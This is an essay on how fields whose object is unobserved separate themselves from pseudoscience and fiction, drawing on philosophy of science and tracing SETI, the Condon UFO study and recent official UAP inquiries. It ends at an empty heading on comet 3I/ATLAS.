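# How sciences of things not yet observed separate themselves from pseudoscience and science fiction

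## What boundary work is, and why a field without its object needs it

An anticipatory field is a research field whose central object nobody has yet observed or built. Astronomers who look for signs of alien technology work in one. So do engineers who design molecular assemblers (machines that would put materials together atom by atom), biologists who want to lengthen human life far beyond its present limits, and computer scientists who worry about machines much more intelligent than their makers. These researchers apply for grants and send papers to journals as other scientists do, but they cannot settle a doubt about their subject by producing an example of it.

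Ordinary science often concerns things that nobody has seen. Astronomers believed in Neptune before they saw it because Uranus had strayed from its predicted path and something had to explain that. An anticipatory field usually lacks such evidence, because no agreed measurement needs an alien transmitter or a molecular assembler to explain it. Funders and colleagues therefore judge the field by other signs, such as its methods, the researchers' credentials and what the subject reminds them of. They tend to suspect that the researchers are either cranks or storytellers. Researchers try to answer such suspicions through what sociologists call boundary work, which is whatever scientists say and do to place some activities inside science and others outside it.

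Boundary work would take much less effort if philosophers agreed on a rule for telling science from everything else. They have long looked for one.

### The search for a rule

The demarcation problem is the question of what, if anything, distinguishes science from non-science. Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, gave the best-known answer, and traced it to the summer of 1919, when he and his fellow students in Vienna were arguing about Einstein, Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler. He was troubled that the followers of Marx, Freud and Adler could explain anything that happened. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian would attribute the first man's act to repression and the second's to sublimation, while an Adlerian would attribute both to feelings of inferiority. Popper was not asking which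 theory was right, and few in his circle would have said that they believed Einstein's theory of gravitation.

Einstein took a risk when he predicted from his theory that stars close to the sun would appear to have moved slightly outwards. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse, and if the photographs had shown no shift, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it, and that confirmations count only when they come from predictions that could easily have failed. He allowed for degrees, since some theories are more exposed to refutation than others.

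Falsifiability is an awkward criterion for anticipatory fields because some of their claims could be confirmed but not refuted. One good detection would establish the claim that there is a civilisation with radio transmitters somewhere in the galaxy, but no search that anybody could finish would refute it. Similarly, the claim that somebody could build a molecular assembler survives each failed design, because another design might work. Larry Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, pointed out that Popper's criterion leaves the standing of such existence claims unclear even when the evidence for them is excellent, and his examples included the claim that there are atoms. Researchers can partly avoid this difficulty by narrowing the claim. If they claim that there is a transmitter of a certain power, within a certain distance, on certain frequencies, then finding no signal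 would refute that claim, but not the broader idea that led them to search.

Laudan's main complaint was that Popper's falsifiability criterion lets in far too much. Flat-Earthers, astrologers and Bigfoot hunters all count as scientific if they name some observation, however improbable, that would change their minds. Even a doctrine that has failed every test qualifies, because its failures show that it can be tested. Popper might not have minded, since he had said from the start that science often errs and that pseudoscience may stumble on the truth. But Laudan saw little value in a criterion that gave no guidance about what to believe.

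Laudan also argued more generally that a useful criterion must roughly match what people already call science, identify some respect in which scientific claims have better support than others, and be precise enough to apply. It must also give necessary and sufficient conditions, because otherwise nobody could use it to say that evolutionary theory is science and creationism is not. He rejected the criteria philosophers had proposed. From Aristotle to the eighteenth century they relied on certainty, but nineteenth-century thinkers accepted that any theory may need correcting. Their successors turned to scientific method but could not agree on what it was. The logical positivists tried verifiability, which excludes universal laws and counts the claim that the Earth is flat as scientific. Being well tested fails too, because much of science is speculative, while any carpenter has solid evidence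 that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint. Laudan concluded that the activities we call scientific share no feature that could serve as a criterion, and that the demarcation problem is a pseudo-problem. He thought we should ask whether a belief is well founded instead of whether it is scientific.

Laudan gives the example of a scientist discussing a conjecture that nobody has tested, when nobody is yet sure what a robust test would look like. He asks whether the scientist has stopped doing science, and he clearly expected the answer no. That is some comfort to researchers in an anticipatory field, though not much, because Laudan wanted to ask about evidence instead of whether something counts as science, and such a field has little evidence about its central object.

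### Demarcation by degrees

Philosophers did not let the matter rest there. Massimo Pigliucci, in *The Demarcation Problem*, replied to Laudan in a 2013 volume that he edited with Maarten Boudry, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* credits that volume with a revival of the whole debate. He gave up the search for necessary and sufficient conditions and denied that this was much of a loss. Ludwig Wittgenstein had observed that nobody can define "game" in that way either, and people use the word without trouble, because games resemble one another in overlapping respects. Pigliucci thinks that science is a concept of the same sort. (Not everyone has given up on definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* notes that Sven Ove Hansson still thinks one possible, if each discipline adds criteria of its own.)

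Pigliucci proposed two scales as a start, one for empirical support and one for theoretical coherence. Particle physics and evolutionary biology rank high on both. Much social science has plenty of evidence but not enough theory, and superstring physics has sophisticated theory with no new evidence behind it. Astrology and Intelligent Design sit at the bottom of both scales. He placed the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) among the proto- or quasi-sciences, together with evolutionary psychology. He judged that SETI had no empirical content so far, and that its theoretical foundations were sketchy and had hardly advanced since the 1960s.

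This seems right as a reply to Laudan, since a category with blurred edges can still be useful. Few people have trouble telling noon from midnight because of dusk. But the scheme is less helpful for the fields that most need it, because its single scale for empirical support puts fields that have no evidence yet beside fields that have evidence against them. SETI scores low because its searches have found nothing, while astrology scores low because, as Pigliucci stresses, astrologers have failed properly controlled tests. An anticipatory field starts near the bottom of that scale by definition, so its place in the scheme depends almost entirely on how good its theory looks, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Pigliucci suggested that fuzzy logic, which deals in degrees of truth, might make the scales rigorous, but conceded that the necessary measurements would be controversial.

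In the meantime somebody has to judge, and the people who judge have interests.

### From the line to the people who draw it

The word "pseudoscience" goes back at least to 1796, when a historian applied it to alchemy, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it has always been a term of abuse. Because people apply it to others, it is natural to ask who is using it, against whom and for what purpose. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Thomas Gieryn (1983) in effect replaced the philosophers' question with this one. He noted that while scholars argued over whether anyone could separate science from non-science, others were doing so every day without a definition. School administrators included chemistry in the curriculum and left out alchemy, and the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, gave money to physicists but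 not to psychics. To find out how the separation was made, Gieryn examined what scientists say about science to the public and to politicians. He defined boundary work as scientists' attribution of selected characteristics to science in order to build a social boundary around it.

His best example is John Tyndall, the physicist who followed Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London and lectured there to lay audiences. Victorian scientists had few posts and little money, and Tyndall saw the churches and the engineers as obstacles. The churches had authority over what people believed about nature, and much control over what schools and universities taught. Many Britons thought the engineers had built the steam engines and the telegraph without any help from scientists. Tyndall argued against both groups, and he described science differently each time.

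To distinguish science from religion, he presented science as empirical and useful. He said that scientists check their theories against observed facts, whereas theologians resent the idea of a check, and he left religion the consolations of poetry and feeling. When he compared science with engineering, he presented it as theoretical. In an 1876 lecture on fermentation, he said that brewers had learned from long experience how to succeed but not why their methods worked, so they could not explain why a batch went sour. He also now argued that science did not need to be useful, since no one demands practical value of Homer's *Iliad*.

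Gieryn found good reasons for the switch. If Tyndall had defended science only by its industrial profits, the government could have replied, as Gladstone often did, that industrialists should pay for it. Gieryn did not think Tyndall was lying on either occasion. Science really is both empirical and theoretical, pure and applied, and a scientist speaking in public can choose which side to emphasize. A field that lacks its object has an obvious reason to emphasize the theoretical side. When distinguishing science from engineering, Tyndall himself said that we cannot explain the objects of experience without appealing to objects that lie beyond it, an argument that would not have suited his case against religion.

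The other main example is a dispute among people who all claimed to be scientists. Phrenologists held that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty, and that one could read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. Their leading advocate in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh was George Combe. Until about 1820 the public largely considered him a legitimate scientist, but the anatomists at the city's medical school did not. They and their allies said that his religious and political ambitions had spoiled his judgement and that his theories were too vague to test. When the philosopher William Hamilton reported measurements of the cerebellum that contradicted one of Combe's claims, Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. The two sides also disagreed about who was entitled to judge phrenology. Combe told his audiences to observe nature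 for themselves, and compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton. Hamilton challenged him to name a single practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology.

The anatomists won. Combe failed to get the university's chair of Logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science never gave him the phrenological section he wanted. Physiological psychologists later took up some phrenological ideas but still excluded the phrenologists.

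### Three kinds of boundary work

Gieryn distinguished the cases by what the scientists were after.

- **Expansion** is boundary work that claims for science a domain held by another profession or authority. Tyndall did this to the clergy and the engineers.
- **Expulsion** is boundary work that excludes rivals who claim to be scientists, by calling them pseudoscientists or amateurs. The Edinburgh anatomists did this to Combe. The 1983 article treats it as a way of monopolising authority and resources.
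- **Protection of autonomy** is boundary work that shields scientists from outside control, or from blame for how others use their work.

Gieryn illustrated protected autonomy with a then-recent dispute over publishing American research. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was using published research to build weapons, and in August 1982 the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. In September, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences answered that basic research at universities had contributed very little to the problem, and that the government should look instead at equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. The panel thus set basic science apart from technology when discussing controls, but it linked the two when discussing funding, reminding legislators that American technological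 leadership rested on this research.

In all these cases, the people drawing the line already had a secure place inside it, or at least, like Tyndall, a famous lecture hall. Researchers in an anticipatory field often lack that security. Established colleagues may be trying to exclude them while they try to exclude others, and publicly excluding others is one way to look like an insider. We should therefore expect these researchers to be rather hard on the groups closest to their own, even when they share some questions.

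### What the account cannot settle

In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn (1998) returned to Tyndall and to Edinburgh, added cases such as cold fusion and organic farming, and found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science. A reader might be tempted to take all this as debunking and conclude that Combe just had worse luck or fewer friends.

An account of how scientists drew a line, and of what they gained by it, does not show that they drew it in the wrong place. The anatomists had reputations and a division of academic labour to protect, and phrenology threatened both, but skull bumps still do not reveal character. Deciding whether the line was in the right place requires examining the claims themselves, as Laudan recommended. Hamilton's objection that Combe could explain away any measurement is a good one, and close to the one Popper made against the astrologers.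 Nor does the account vindicate the people who were excluded. Any crank can compare himself to Galileo, but the comparison proves nothing until somebody has checked whether he is right, as Galileo was.

Conversely, a field may gain laboratories, journals and government grants through skilful boundary work while its central object remains unobserved.

### The border with fiction

The rivals Gieryn describes all wanted something that scientists had. Combe wanted to be believed as a scientist, and the Victorian clergy wanted authority over questions of natural fact. A novelist who writes about invading Martians wants neither. Gieryn remarked in passing that people today regard art and folklore as complements to science rather than competitors. He did not pursue the point because it involved no competitor.

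For most sciences this is reasonable, because chemists don't lose grants over novels about chemistry. An anticipatory field is more exposed because the public often met its subject first in a story, and while the object remains unobserved, that story may be the only picture people have of it. A funder who hears "alien signals" or "intelligent machines" thinks of a film, and the research looks sillier as a result, even though the film-makers have said nothing false about it. We can call this contamination by fiction: a field loses standing because its subject resembles a familiar story, though the story claims no scientific authority. One common result is the giggle factor, the ridicule that makes funders, politicians and colleagues avoid a subject whatever the quality of the work.

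This second border, with science fiction, is an addition to Gieryn's scheme. It needs separate treatment because the methods scientists use against pseudoscience do not work on fiction. Scientists can test a pseudoscientist's claims and publish the failures, or keep him out of their journals and lecture halls. Refuting a film would not help, even if it were possible, because nobody took it for evidence, so scientists can only try to make their field resemble fiction less.

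Tyndall's handling of religion shows how critics can use the same border against a field. He called Genesis a beautiful poem rather than a bad scientific treatise, and said it did harm only when people read it as science. This made religion a complement to science instead of a competitor. Calling a research programme "science fiction" works similarly. The critic need not find an error, or even accuse the researchers of bad science, because he has classed their work as fiction, where the question of scientific error does not come up.

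A field accused of being both pseudoscience and science fiction may find that answering one charge makes the other worse. Popper criticized soothsayers for making predictions so vague that they could hardly be wrong. A field can avoid that criticism by specifying what a machine would do or what a signal would look like, and by what date it would appear. But good science-fiction writers also describe in detail things that do not yet exist.

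## SETI and UFO research, 1947 to 1982

When the astronomer Frank Drake first used a radio telescope to listen for alien transmitters, in 1960, he had no observations to build on. People interested in unidentified flying objects (UFOs) had many, because Americans had by then sent the Air Force more than 6,500 reports of strange things in the sky. Many Americans believed that some of these were spacecraft. Both subjects raised the possibility of intelligent life beyond the Earth, and several scientists took part in both. Yet SETI researchers went on to publish in leading journals and receive money from NASA, while UFO research lost its only official sponsor in 1969.

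### Flying saucers and the Robertson Panel

Reports of flying saucers began with a newspaper mistake. On 24 June 1947 the amateur pilot Kenneth Arnold saw nine objects flying in formation near Mount Rainier, Washington. In *Alien life is no joke*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank writes that Arnold described crescent-shaped craft that moved like a saucer skipped across water. Reporters took the saucer to be the shape of the craft, and a Chicago paper announced "Supersonic Flying Saucers". Within six months more than 140 newspapers had run the story. People all over the country then began to see saucers, which is some evidence that the headlines affected what they reported.

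The Air Force set up a small office, known from 1952 as Project Blue Book, to deal with the reports. The office counted 169 reports in 1951 and 1,501 in 1952, according to *Background and Framework*, the opening chapter of Paul McCarthy's study of the physicist James McDonald. The CIA grew worried and in January 1953 assembled five scientists under Howard Robertson, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology. They included the physicist Luis Alvarez and the astronomer Thornton Page. J. Allen Hynek, the astronomer who advised the Air Force on UFOs, attended most of the sessions.

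According to the CIA's *Report of Meeting of Scientific Advisory Panel on Unidentified Flying Objects* (1953), the panel examined eight sightings in detail and about fifteen others more quickly. The best evidence it saw was a colour film of bright objects over Tremonton, Utah. Navy analysts had spent about 1,000 hours on the film and concluded that the objects gave off their own light and were not birds, balloons or aircraft. The panel disagreed because the analysts had measured brightness from a copy of the film and had no data on how strongly birds or balloons reflect sunlight. After watching a film of seagulls in bright sun, the panel strongly suspected that the objects were birds. It suggested tests that would probably settle the matter, but thought that investigating every report would waste effort, since the burden of proof lay with the person who made the sighting.

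None of the five ruled out that aliens might visit Earth some day. They found no evidence that any had, and no threat in the objects themselves, but they worried that a flood of worthless reports could clog the channels needed to warn of a Soviet attack. They therefore proposed a programme of training and "debunking", using films, television and perhaps Walt Disney cartoons, on the theory that a conjuring trick loses its appeal once people know how it works. They suggested Hadley Cantril as one of the advisers, a psychologist who had studied the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. They also wanted the government to watch civilian saucer clubs in case subversives used them.

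McCarthy argues that official reassurance had much the same effect as expelling rivals, in Gieryn's sense, although the panel was not doing that, because its members had no scientific territory to defend. Scientists heard that competent people had looked into the matter and saw no need to look for themselves. The "contactees", who claimed to have met the saucers' occupants, made things worse. Many said they had received messages of doom or salvation, and some said they had visited other planets. Hynek and other serious investigators would accept a witness who had seen an occupant but not one who had conversed with it. This was also boundary work, but few people outside the subject noticed the distinction.

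### A proposal in *Nature*

SETI started with two particle physicists at Cornell University, Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison. *Life as-we-don't-know-it* (Marcheselli, 2018), a sociological study of the search for life in space, traces their idea to work on gamma rays, which can cross the galaxy. Gamma rays take a great deal of energy to make, so Cocconi and Morrison turned to radio waves, which take much less and pass easily through interstellar dust and the Earth's atmosphere. They also had to guess which frequency a signal would use. Hydrogen, the most common element in the universe, emits radio waves at about 1,420 megahertz, so radio astronomers anywhere would be likely to build a receiver for that frequency early on. They published the proposal in *Nature* in 1959, conceding that the chance of success was hard to estimate but adding that it was zero if nobody searched.

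Drake had reached the same idea independently. In 1960, at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia, he listened for signals from two stars similar to the Sun. He called the project Ozma, after the princess in the Oz books. He told Marcheselli that life in space was then a taboo subject for a young astronomer, and that he got away with the search because the observatory's director, Otto Struve, believed in such life and was too eminent for anyone to attack.

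Part of SETI's early respectability came from the reputations of Struve and *Nature*, but its methods also differed from those of UFO research. Drake chose where to point his telescope and which frequency to listen to, and Frank stresses how careful Drake was about misleading signals. If Drake heard something odd, he could point the telescope away from the star and see whether the signal stopped. A UFO investigator usually arrived after the object had gone and had to rely on untrained witnesses and instruments set up for other purposes.

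### The Drake equation

In 1961 Drake called a small meeting at Green Bank. The guests included Morrison, the young astronomer Carl Sagan, the biochemist Melvin Calvin, who learned during the meeting that he had won a Nobel Prize, and John Lilly, who studied communication with dolphins. As an agenda Drake wrote down the things one would need to know in order to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy might be sending signals:

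N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- **N** is the number of civilisations in the galaxy whose signals we might detect now.
- **R*** is the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year.
- **fp** is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- **ne** is the average number of planets suitable for life around each star that has planets.
- **fl** is the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins.
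- **fi** is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves.
- **fc** is the fraction of intelligent species that send signals across interstellar space.
- **L** is the number of years for which such a civilisation goes on sending them.

The first six factors of the Drake equation multiply to give the rate at which new signalling civilisations appear. Multiplying that rate by how long each one lasts gives N, the number that exist at any time, just as a town with ten births a year and an average life of seventy years will settle at about 700 people. Suppose that one star forms each year, half of all stars have planets, and each of those stars has two suitable planets. Suppose also that life and intelligence always arise on suitable planets, and that one intelligent species in ten sends signals. Then a new civilisation appears every ten years. If each lasts 10,000 years, there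 are 1,000 in the galaxy at once, but if they destroy themselves after a century, there are ten. If they last 10,000 years but life begins on only one suitable planet in a million, N falls to 0.001, so we should expect to find nobody.

Nobody in 1961 knew the value of any factor in the Drake equation after the first, and the last four remain guesses. Bernard Oliver and John Billingham, who championed the equation, called it a way to compress a large amount of ignorance into a small space. Marcheselli thinks this mattered little, because Drake had never meant anyone to solve it. The equation divided one large question into parts that astronomers, biologists and social scientists could each recognise as part of their field. It also let them discuss aliens in terms of probability, which set them apart from religion and from flying saucer enthusiasts. Jill Tarter, who joined the field in the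 1970s, told Marcheselli how exciting it was that scientists and engineers could now try to answer a question that people had always taken to priests and philosophers, a change that fits what Gieryn called expansion.

Marcheselli also finds that SETI's critics had to argue in terms of the Drake equation. When the biologist Ernst Mayr argued against SETI in the 1990s, he went through the equation's factors one at a time and put in lower values. He could conclude that the search was unlikely to succeed, but debating its odds made it hard to dismiss SETI as nonsense.

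This is a convincing account of why the equation was useful, but the equation should not get all the credit for making the subject credible. When Drake explained to Marcheselli how mathematics had done this, he talked about signal strength. He could calculate how powerful a transmitter at a given distance would have to be for his telescope to detect it. That calculation is ordinary radio engineering, and it allows a search that finds nothing to refute at least a narrow claim about transmitters. The equation doesn't allow such a test, because optimists and pessimists can always get the large or small N they expect, and no observation astronomers could make in the 1960s would have ruled out either result.

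### The Condon study

UFO research had its chance to gain scientific standing in 1966. After another wave of sightings, a committee of Air Force advisers, including Sagan, recommended that universities study selected cases in more depth than Blue Book could with one officer, a sergeant and a secretary. The University of Colorado took the contract that autumn. Edward Condon, a former head of the National Bureau of Standards and one of the best-known physicists in the country, directed the study. Physics Today's *Edward Condon* puts the study's cost at $496,000 and the team at 37 experts.

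Condon's staff took some cases from old files and sent small teams to investigate new ones while memories were fresh. They interviewed witnesses and analysed photographs and radar records, and specialists wrote chapters on mirages, radar echoes and the psychology of perception. The final report, published in January 1969, ran to nearly 1,000 pages and contained 59 numbered case studies. In its opening section, *Conclusions and Recommendations*, Condon wrote that 21 years of UFO study had added nothing to scientific knowledge and that further extensive study was probably not justified. He also advised teachers to stop giving pupils credit for schoolwork based on UFO books.

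Many of the case studies in the Condon Report attributed the sighting to a balloon, a planet or a hoax, but a subcommittee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, the professional society of aerospace engineers, calculated that about 30 per cent of the cases had no explanation. Some of the staff went further, including the astronomer William Hartmann, who analysed two photographs that an Oregon farmer took in 1950 and wrote that everything he had checked was consistent with an extraordinary metallic disc having flown past. In *An Analysis of the Condon Report on the Colorado UFO Project*, the Stanford physicist Peter Sturrock explains how the report's conclusions could differ from its contents. The staff wrote up their own investigations, while Condon wrote the conclusions and the main summary himself, and they had not all agreed on a common position.

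By then a memorandum had already given the study a bad name among UFO investigators. Robert Low, a Colorado administrator who became the project's coordinator, wrote it in August 1966, when the university was deciding whether it could accept the contract without looking foolish. He suggested that "the trick" would be to describe the project so that the public saw a totally objective study, while scientists saw a group of nonbelievers trying to be objective but with almost no expectation of finding a saucer. He also proposed to concentrate on the people who reported UFOs rather than on the objects. A staff member found the memo in the files in 1967, and a copy reached McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona and the most active scientific champion of UFO research. Condon dismissed two of the people involved, and *Look* published the story in May 1968.

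Low's "trick" may have been a plan to deceive, or loose talk from an administrator trying to reassure nervous professors. Either way, he described the project differently to two audiences, much as Tyndall had done with science as a whole. Condon said that he had not seen the memo until 1968. But in January 1967, three months into the work, he had told an audience that he was inclined to recommend that the government get out of the UFO business. Swords, in *For the Scientific Study of UFOs*, argues that personalities and politics had settled the project's conclusions in advance. They may well have settled Condon's, but it doesn't follow that his staff misidentified the balloons, and if they were all working to a fixed conclusion, it is odd that they left so many cases open.

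A National Academy of Sciences panel of eleven scientists reviewed Condon's report before publication, approved its methods and recommendations, and judged visits by extraterrestrials the least likely explanation for UFOs. The Air Force announced the end of Blue Book in December 1969. Murphy's *The Post-Era of Project BlueBook* reports that 701 of the project's more than 12,000 cases remained unexplained. This share, under 6 per cent, is not comparable with the much higher Colorado figure, because Condon's staff had gone looking for puzzling cases.

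The critics objected on different grounds. McDonald thought the best cases, in which radar and witnesses seemed to agree, were good evidence for extraterrestrial craft. He complained that Condon had examined too few of them and explained several with bad physics. Hynek, who had grown less sceptical over the years, objected that Condon had in effect asked whether UFOs were alien spaceships, and that a negative answer would not show that every report had a familiar cause. The aerospace engineers took no position on spaceships. In 1970 they said they found no basis in the report for Condon's prediction that further study would yield nothing, and they recommended a moderate continuing effort with better instruments.

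The engineers' objection seems to me the hardest to answer, because it doesn't depend on believing in aliens. Condon was making a reasonable forecast about research, since cases with poor data tend to stay unexplained however long people study them, but he presented it as a finding of the case studies. He also had little interest in what the other side could add. McDonald, Hynek and Sagan had all spoken at a congressional symposium in July 1968. In the *Summary of the Study*, Condon treated the symposium's record as the strongest case that advocates of more research could make, and found nothing in it that required any change.

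### A debate in Boston and a survey

Sagan and Page thought scientists should argue about UFOs in public. They organised a symposium on the subject at the December 1969 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in Boston, days after the Air Force closed Blue Book. Condon tried hard to stop it, and is on record as appealing to Vice President Spiro Agnew. He had written that anyone who published or taught pseudoscience as established truth should be publicly horsewhipped.

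The meeting went ahead. The programme included McDonald and Hynek as well as the Harvard astronomer Donald Menzel, who had written two books explaining saucers away. Drake spoke about how quickly witnesses to a bright meteor get the details wrong. Neither organiser believed in alien visitors. Page had signed the 1953 recommendation to strip UFOs of their "aura of mystery", and Sagan often used SETI's own optimistic assumptions to argue against the saucers. If there are a million civilisations in the galaxy, and each sends one ship a year to a star picked at random from 100 billion, then a ship should reach the Sun about once in 100,000 years. This estimate assumes that the aliens have no reason to prefer the Sun. Sagan and Page published the papers in 1972 as *UFO's: A Scientific Debate*. They had drawn the same line as Condon, but by answering the other side's claims instead of excluding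 them.

Sturrock tried to find out how many astronomers agreed with Condon by writing to all 2,611 members of the American Astronomical Society, and published the results in 1977. He got 1,356 replies, or 52 per cent. Asked whether the UFO problem deserved scientific study, 23 per cent answered "certainly", 30 per cent "probably", 27 per cent "possibly", 17 per cent "probably not" and 3 per cent "certainly not". About 5 per cent had seen or recorded something they could not identify.

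Members with an interest in UFOs were presumably more likely to reply. But even if every astronomer who didn't reply was hostile, more than a quarter of the society thought that the subject certainly or probably deserved study, though few of them believed that UFOs were alien spaceships. Nearly all of them gave Sturrock their names, so they were evidently willing to tell a colleague what they thought, but that did not mean they would speak up for the subject in public.

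McDonald's interest in UFOs had already been used to discredit his other work. In 1971 he testified to Congress that a fleet of supersonic airliners could damage the ozone layer and cause skin cancer, and Congressman Silvio Conte of Massachusetts ridiculed him for believing in little men in the sky. McDonald's atmospheric physics was respectable and had nothing to do with UFOs.

### Senator Proxmire's award

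SETI met political opposition even though its supporters had university posts, an equation and telescopes, and their most famous member was a prominent critic of flying saucers. By the early 1970s NASA was considering Project Cyclops, an array of about a thousand radio telescopes, but it settled on much more modest plans. In February 1978 Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin gave the agency his Golden Fleece Award, a monthly prize for wasting public money, because it proposed to spend $14 million to $15 million on the search over seven years. In 1981 he learned that the work had continued and persuaded Congress to bar funding for it in the following year's budget.

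Proxmire argued that there was no evidence of intelligent life outside the solar system and that taxpayers had better uses for the money. Mayr later made a similar complaint. But ridicule made the award effective, and SETI was easy to ridicule. Frank blames UFOs for this "giggle factor", though he concedes that the link was only implicit in Proxmire's case. It became explicit in 1990, when Conte, the congressman who had mocked McDonald, said that anyone who wanted to find aliens could buy a supermarket tabloid for 75 cents. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (Wright and Oman-Reagan, 2017) puts much of the blame on science fiction, especially campy works. The two explanations are hard to separate because, by the 1970s, films and saucer stories had been borrowing from each other for decades, and a senator could joke about aliens without thinking of either.

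Keeping away from ufology did little for SETI. Sagan and his colleagues convinced many other scientists that a radio search was a different activity from collecting sightings, but Proxmire's jokes were meant for voters, who had no reason to care about the difference. The jokes also did lasting harm. *SETI is Part of Astrobiology* (Wright, 2018) describes a vicious circle in which a field without money trains few researchers, and so has few people to make the case for funding it.

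In 1982 Sagan went to see Proxmire, who was worried about nuclear war. According to accounts of the meeting, Sagan dwelt on L, the last term in Drake's equation. A signal from an old civilisation would show that a species can invent nuclear weapons and survive them. Proxmire dropped his opposition. That October Sagan also published a petition in *Science* with about seventy signatories from several countries, including seven Nobel laureates. The signatories disagreed about how common intelligent life was likely to be, but agreed that only a search could settle the question and that no argument from first principles should replace one. Congress restored the money for 1983. NASA later gave the search a duller name, but it was cancelled in 1993.

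## Unidentified phenomena return to official science, 2017 to 2026

After the Air Force closed Project Blue Book in 1969, the American government left UFOs to amateurs and a few scientists for almost forty years, until the Pentagon quietly began studying them again. In December 2017 *The New York Times* revealed that a Pentagon programme started at the urging of Senator Harry Reid had spent $22 million on the subject. The newspaper also published navy videos of objects that the pilots could not identify.

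The Defense Intelligence Agency ran the programme from 2008 to 2012, officially to study future aerospace threats. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Releases Seventh Batch of Declassified UAP Files*, its scope of work listed 12 technical research areas and extended more than 40 years into the future. But its contractor, a company founded by the entrepreneur Robert Bigelow, also went twice in 2010 to a ranch in Utah where people had reported skinwalkers, the shape-changing witches of Navajo tradition. The files include witnesses' drawings of the creatures and mention hair samples. They also include a plan for roughly what a sceptical scientist would have asked for first, a database that would classify old UFO reports in a standard way and grade their reliability.

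### Two official inquiries

Congress held hearings in 2022 and 2023, and in 2022 the Defense Department set up the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) to identify the objects that military personnel report. By then officials called them unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP). In March 2024 AARO published a history of the government's investigations since 1945. It found no evidence that any of them had confirmed alien technology, and it attributed the story that the government hides recovered spacecraft largely to a small group of people who had repeated it to one another. Believers could object that the Pentagon was clearing itself. AARO's account of ordinary sightings is less open to that objection because it agrees with what earlier investigators found. Most reports turn out to concern things like balloons, satellites and birds, according to the summary in IBTimes UK's *Harvard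 Professor Avi Loeb Explains How a New Passive Radar System*.

In 2022 NASA gave sixteen experts, led by the astrophysicist David Spergel, nine months to determine what data the study of UAP would require. They used unclassified material and were not asked to reopen old cases. In September 2023 they reported that the existing data were too poor to explain many sightings. Most of the sensors were designed for other purposes, recordings often lacked basic details about the instrument that made them, and several instruments had rarely recorded the same event. The panel found no evidence pointing to extraterrestrials, though Scientific American's *It's Time to Hear from Social Scientists about UFOs* noted that questions at the press conference were still about aliens and cover-ups.

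This was close to what the aerospace engineers had recommended in reply to Condon in 1970. NASA's panel also argued that stigma was a cause of bad data, because pilots who fear ridicule don't file reports. Some of the panel's members had themselves received abuse for taking part. The panel hoped that NASA's reputation would make reporting more respectable. It also supported adding UAP to the confidential system that collects aviation safety reports, a proposal that one of its members, Michael Gold, later put to Congress.

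### An insider's hypothesis

Unlike George Combe, who never got a university chair, Avi Loeb had one at Harvard, where he led the astronomy department until 2020. He had written hundreds of papers, many on black holes and the formation of galaxies, so nobody could dismiss him as an amateur.

In October 2017 astronomers discovered 'Oumuamua, the first object from another star system seen passing through ours. Its path showed a slight extra push away from the Sun. Comets get such a push from evaporating ice, but 'Oumuamua did not seem to be an active comet. Bialy and Loeb (2018), in *Could Solar Radiation Pressure Explain 'Oumuamua's Peculiar Acceleration?*, asked whether sunlight could be responsible. Light exerts a tiny pressure that weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun, and the extra acceleration fitted that pattern. Sunlight could push the object hard enough only if it had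 about 0.1 grams of mass per square centimetre of surface. If made of likely materials, it would be a sheet between 0.3 and 0.9 millimetres thick. They calculated that such a sheet could cross some 16,000 light-years without being destroyed by gas, dust or its own rotation. Loeb later argued, including in a book, that it might be a light sail, a thin sheet built to be pushed by sunlight.

The calculation shows how thin 'Oumuamua must be if sunlight pushed it, but it is not evidence that sunlight did. Other astronomers took the idea seriously enough to work out its consequences. *'Oumuamua as a light sail* (2021) argued that no sail yet conceived could travel at a good fraction of the speed of light, which is part of what people find appealing about light sails, and that 'Oumuamua would have needed half a billion years to get here from the nearest system it is likely to have come from. *Observable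 tests for the light-sail scenario of interstellar objects* (2022) pointed out that a tumbling sheet seldom faces the Sun squarely, so light would push it sideways as well as outwards, whereas the acceleration that Bialy and Loeb had set out to explain pointed away from the Sun. These are good objections, and Loeb deserves some credit for proposing something definite enough for others to raise them.

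Loeb argues that scientists should not rule out an artificial origin in advance. He founded the Galileo Project at Harvard to search for alien artefacts. In 2023 his team used magnets to collect hundreds of tiny metallic spheres from the Pacific floor, near the possible site of a 2014 meteor crash. According to CBS News' *Harvard professor known for controversial alien theories*, Loeb suggested that the spheres came from a distant planet or from alien technology, while other scholars thought they were more likely volcanic rock or coal ash.

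The project's observatories are harder to object to. The project has three, in Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Nevada, and plans a fourth at Carl Sagan's former home in Ithaca, New York. A passive radar there would detect an object by the existing radio and television signals it reflects, then direct a metre-wide telescope towards it. The telescope would take a sharp image and a spectrum, which might indicate what the object was made of. If this works, UFO investigators will have good instruments running while the object is still there, which they have usually lacked.

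### The comet 3I/ATLAS

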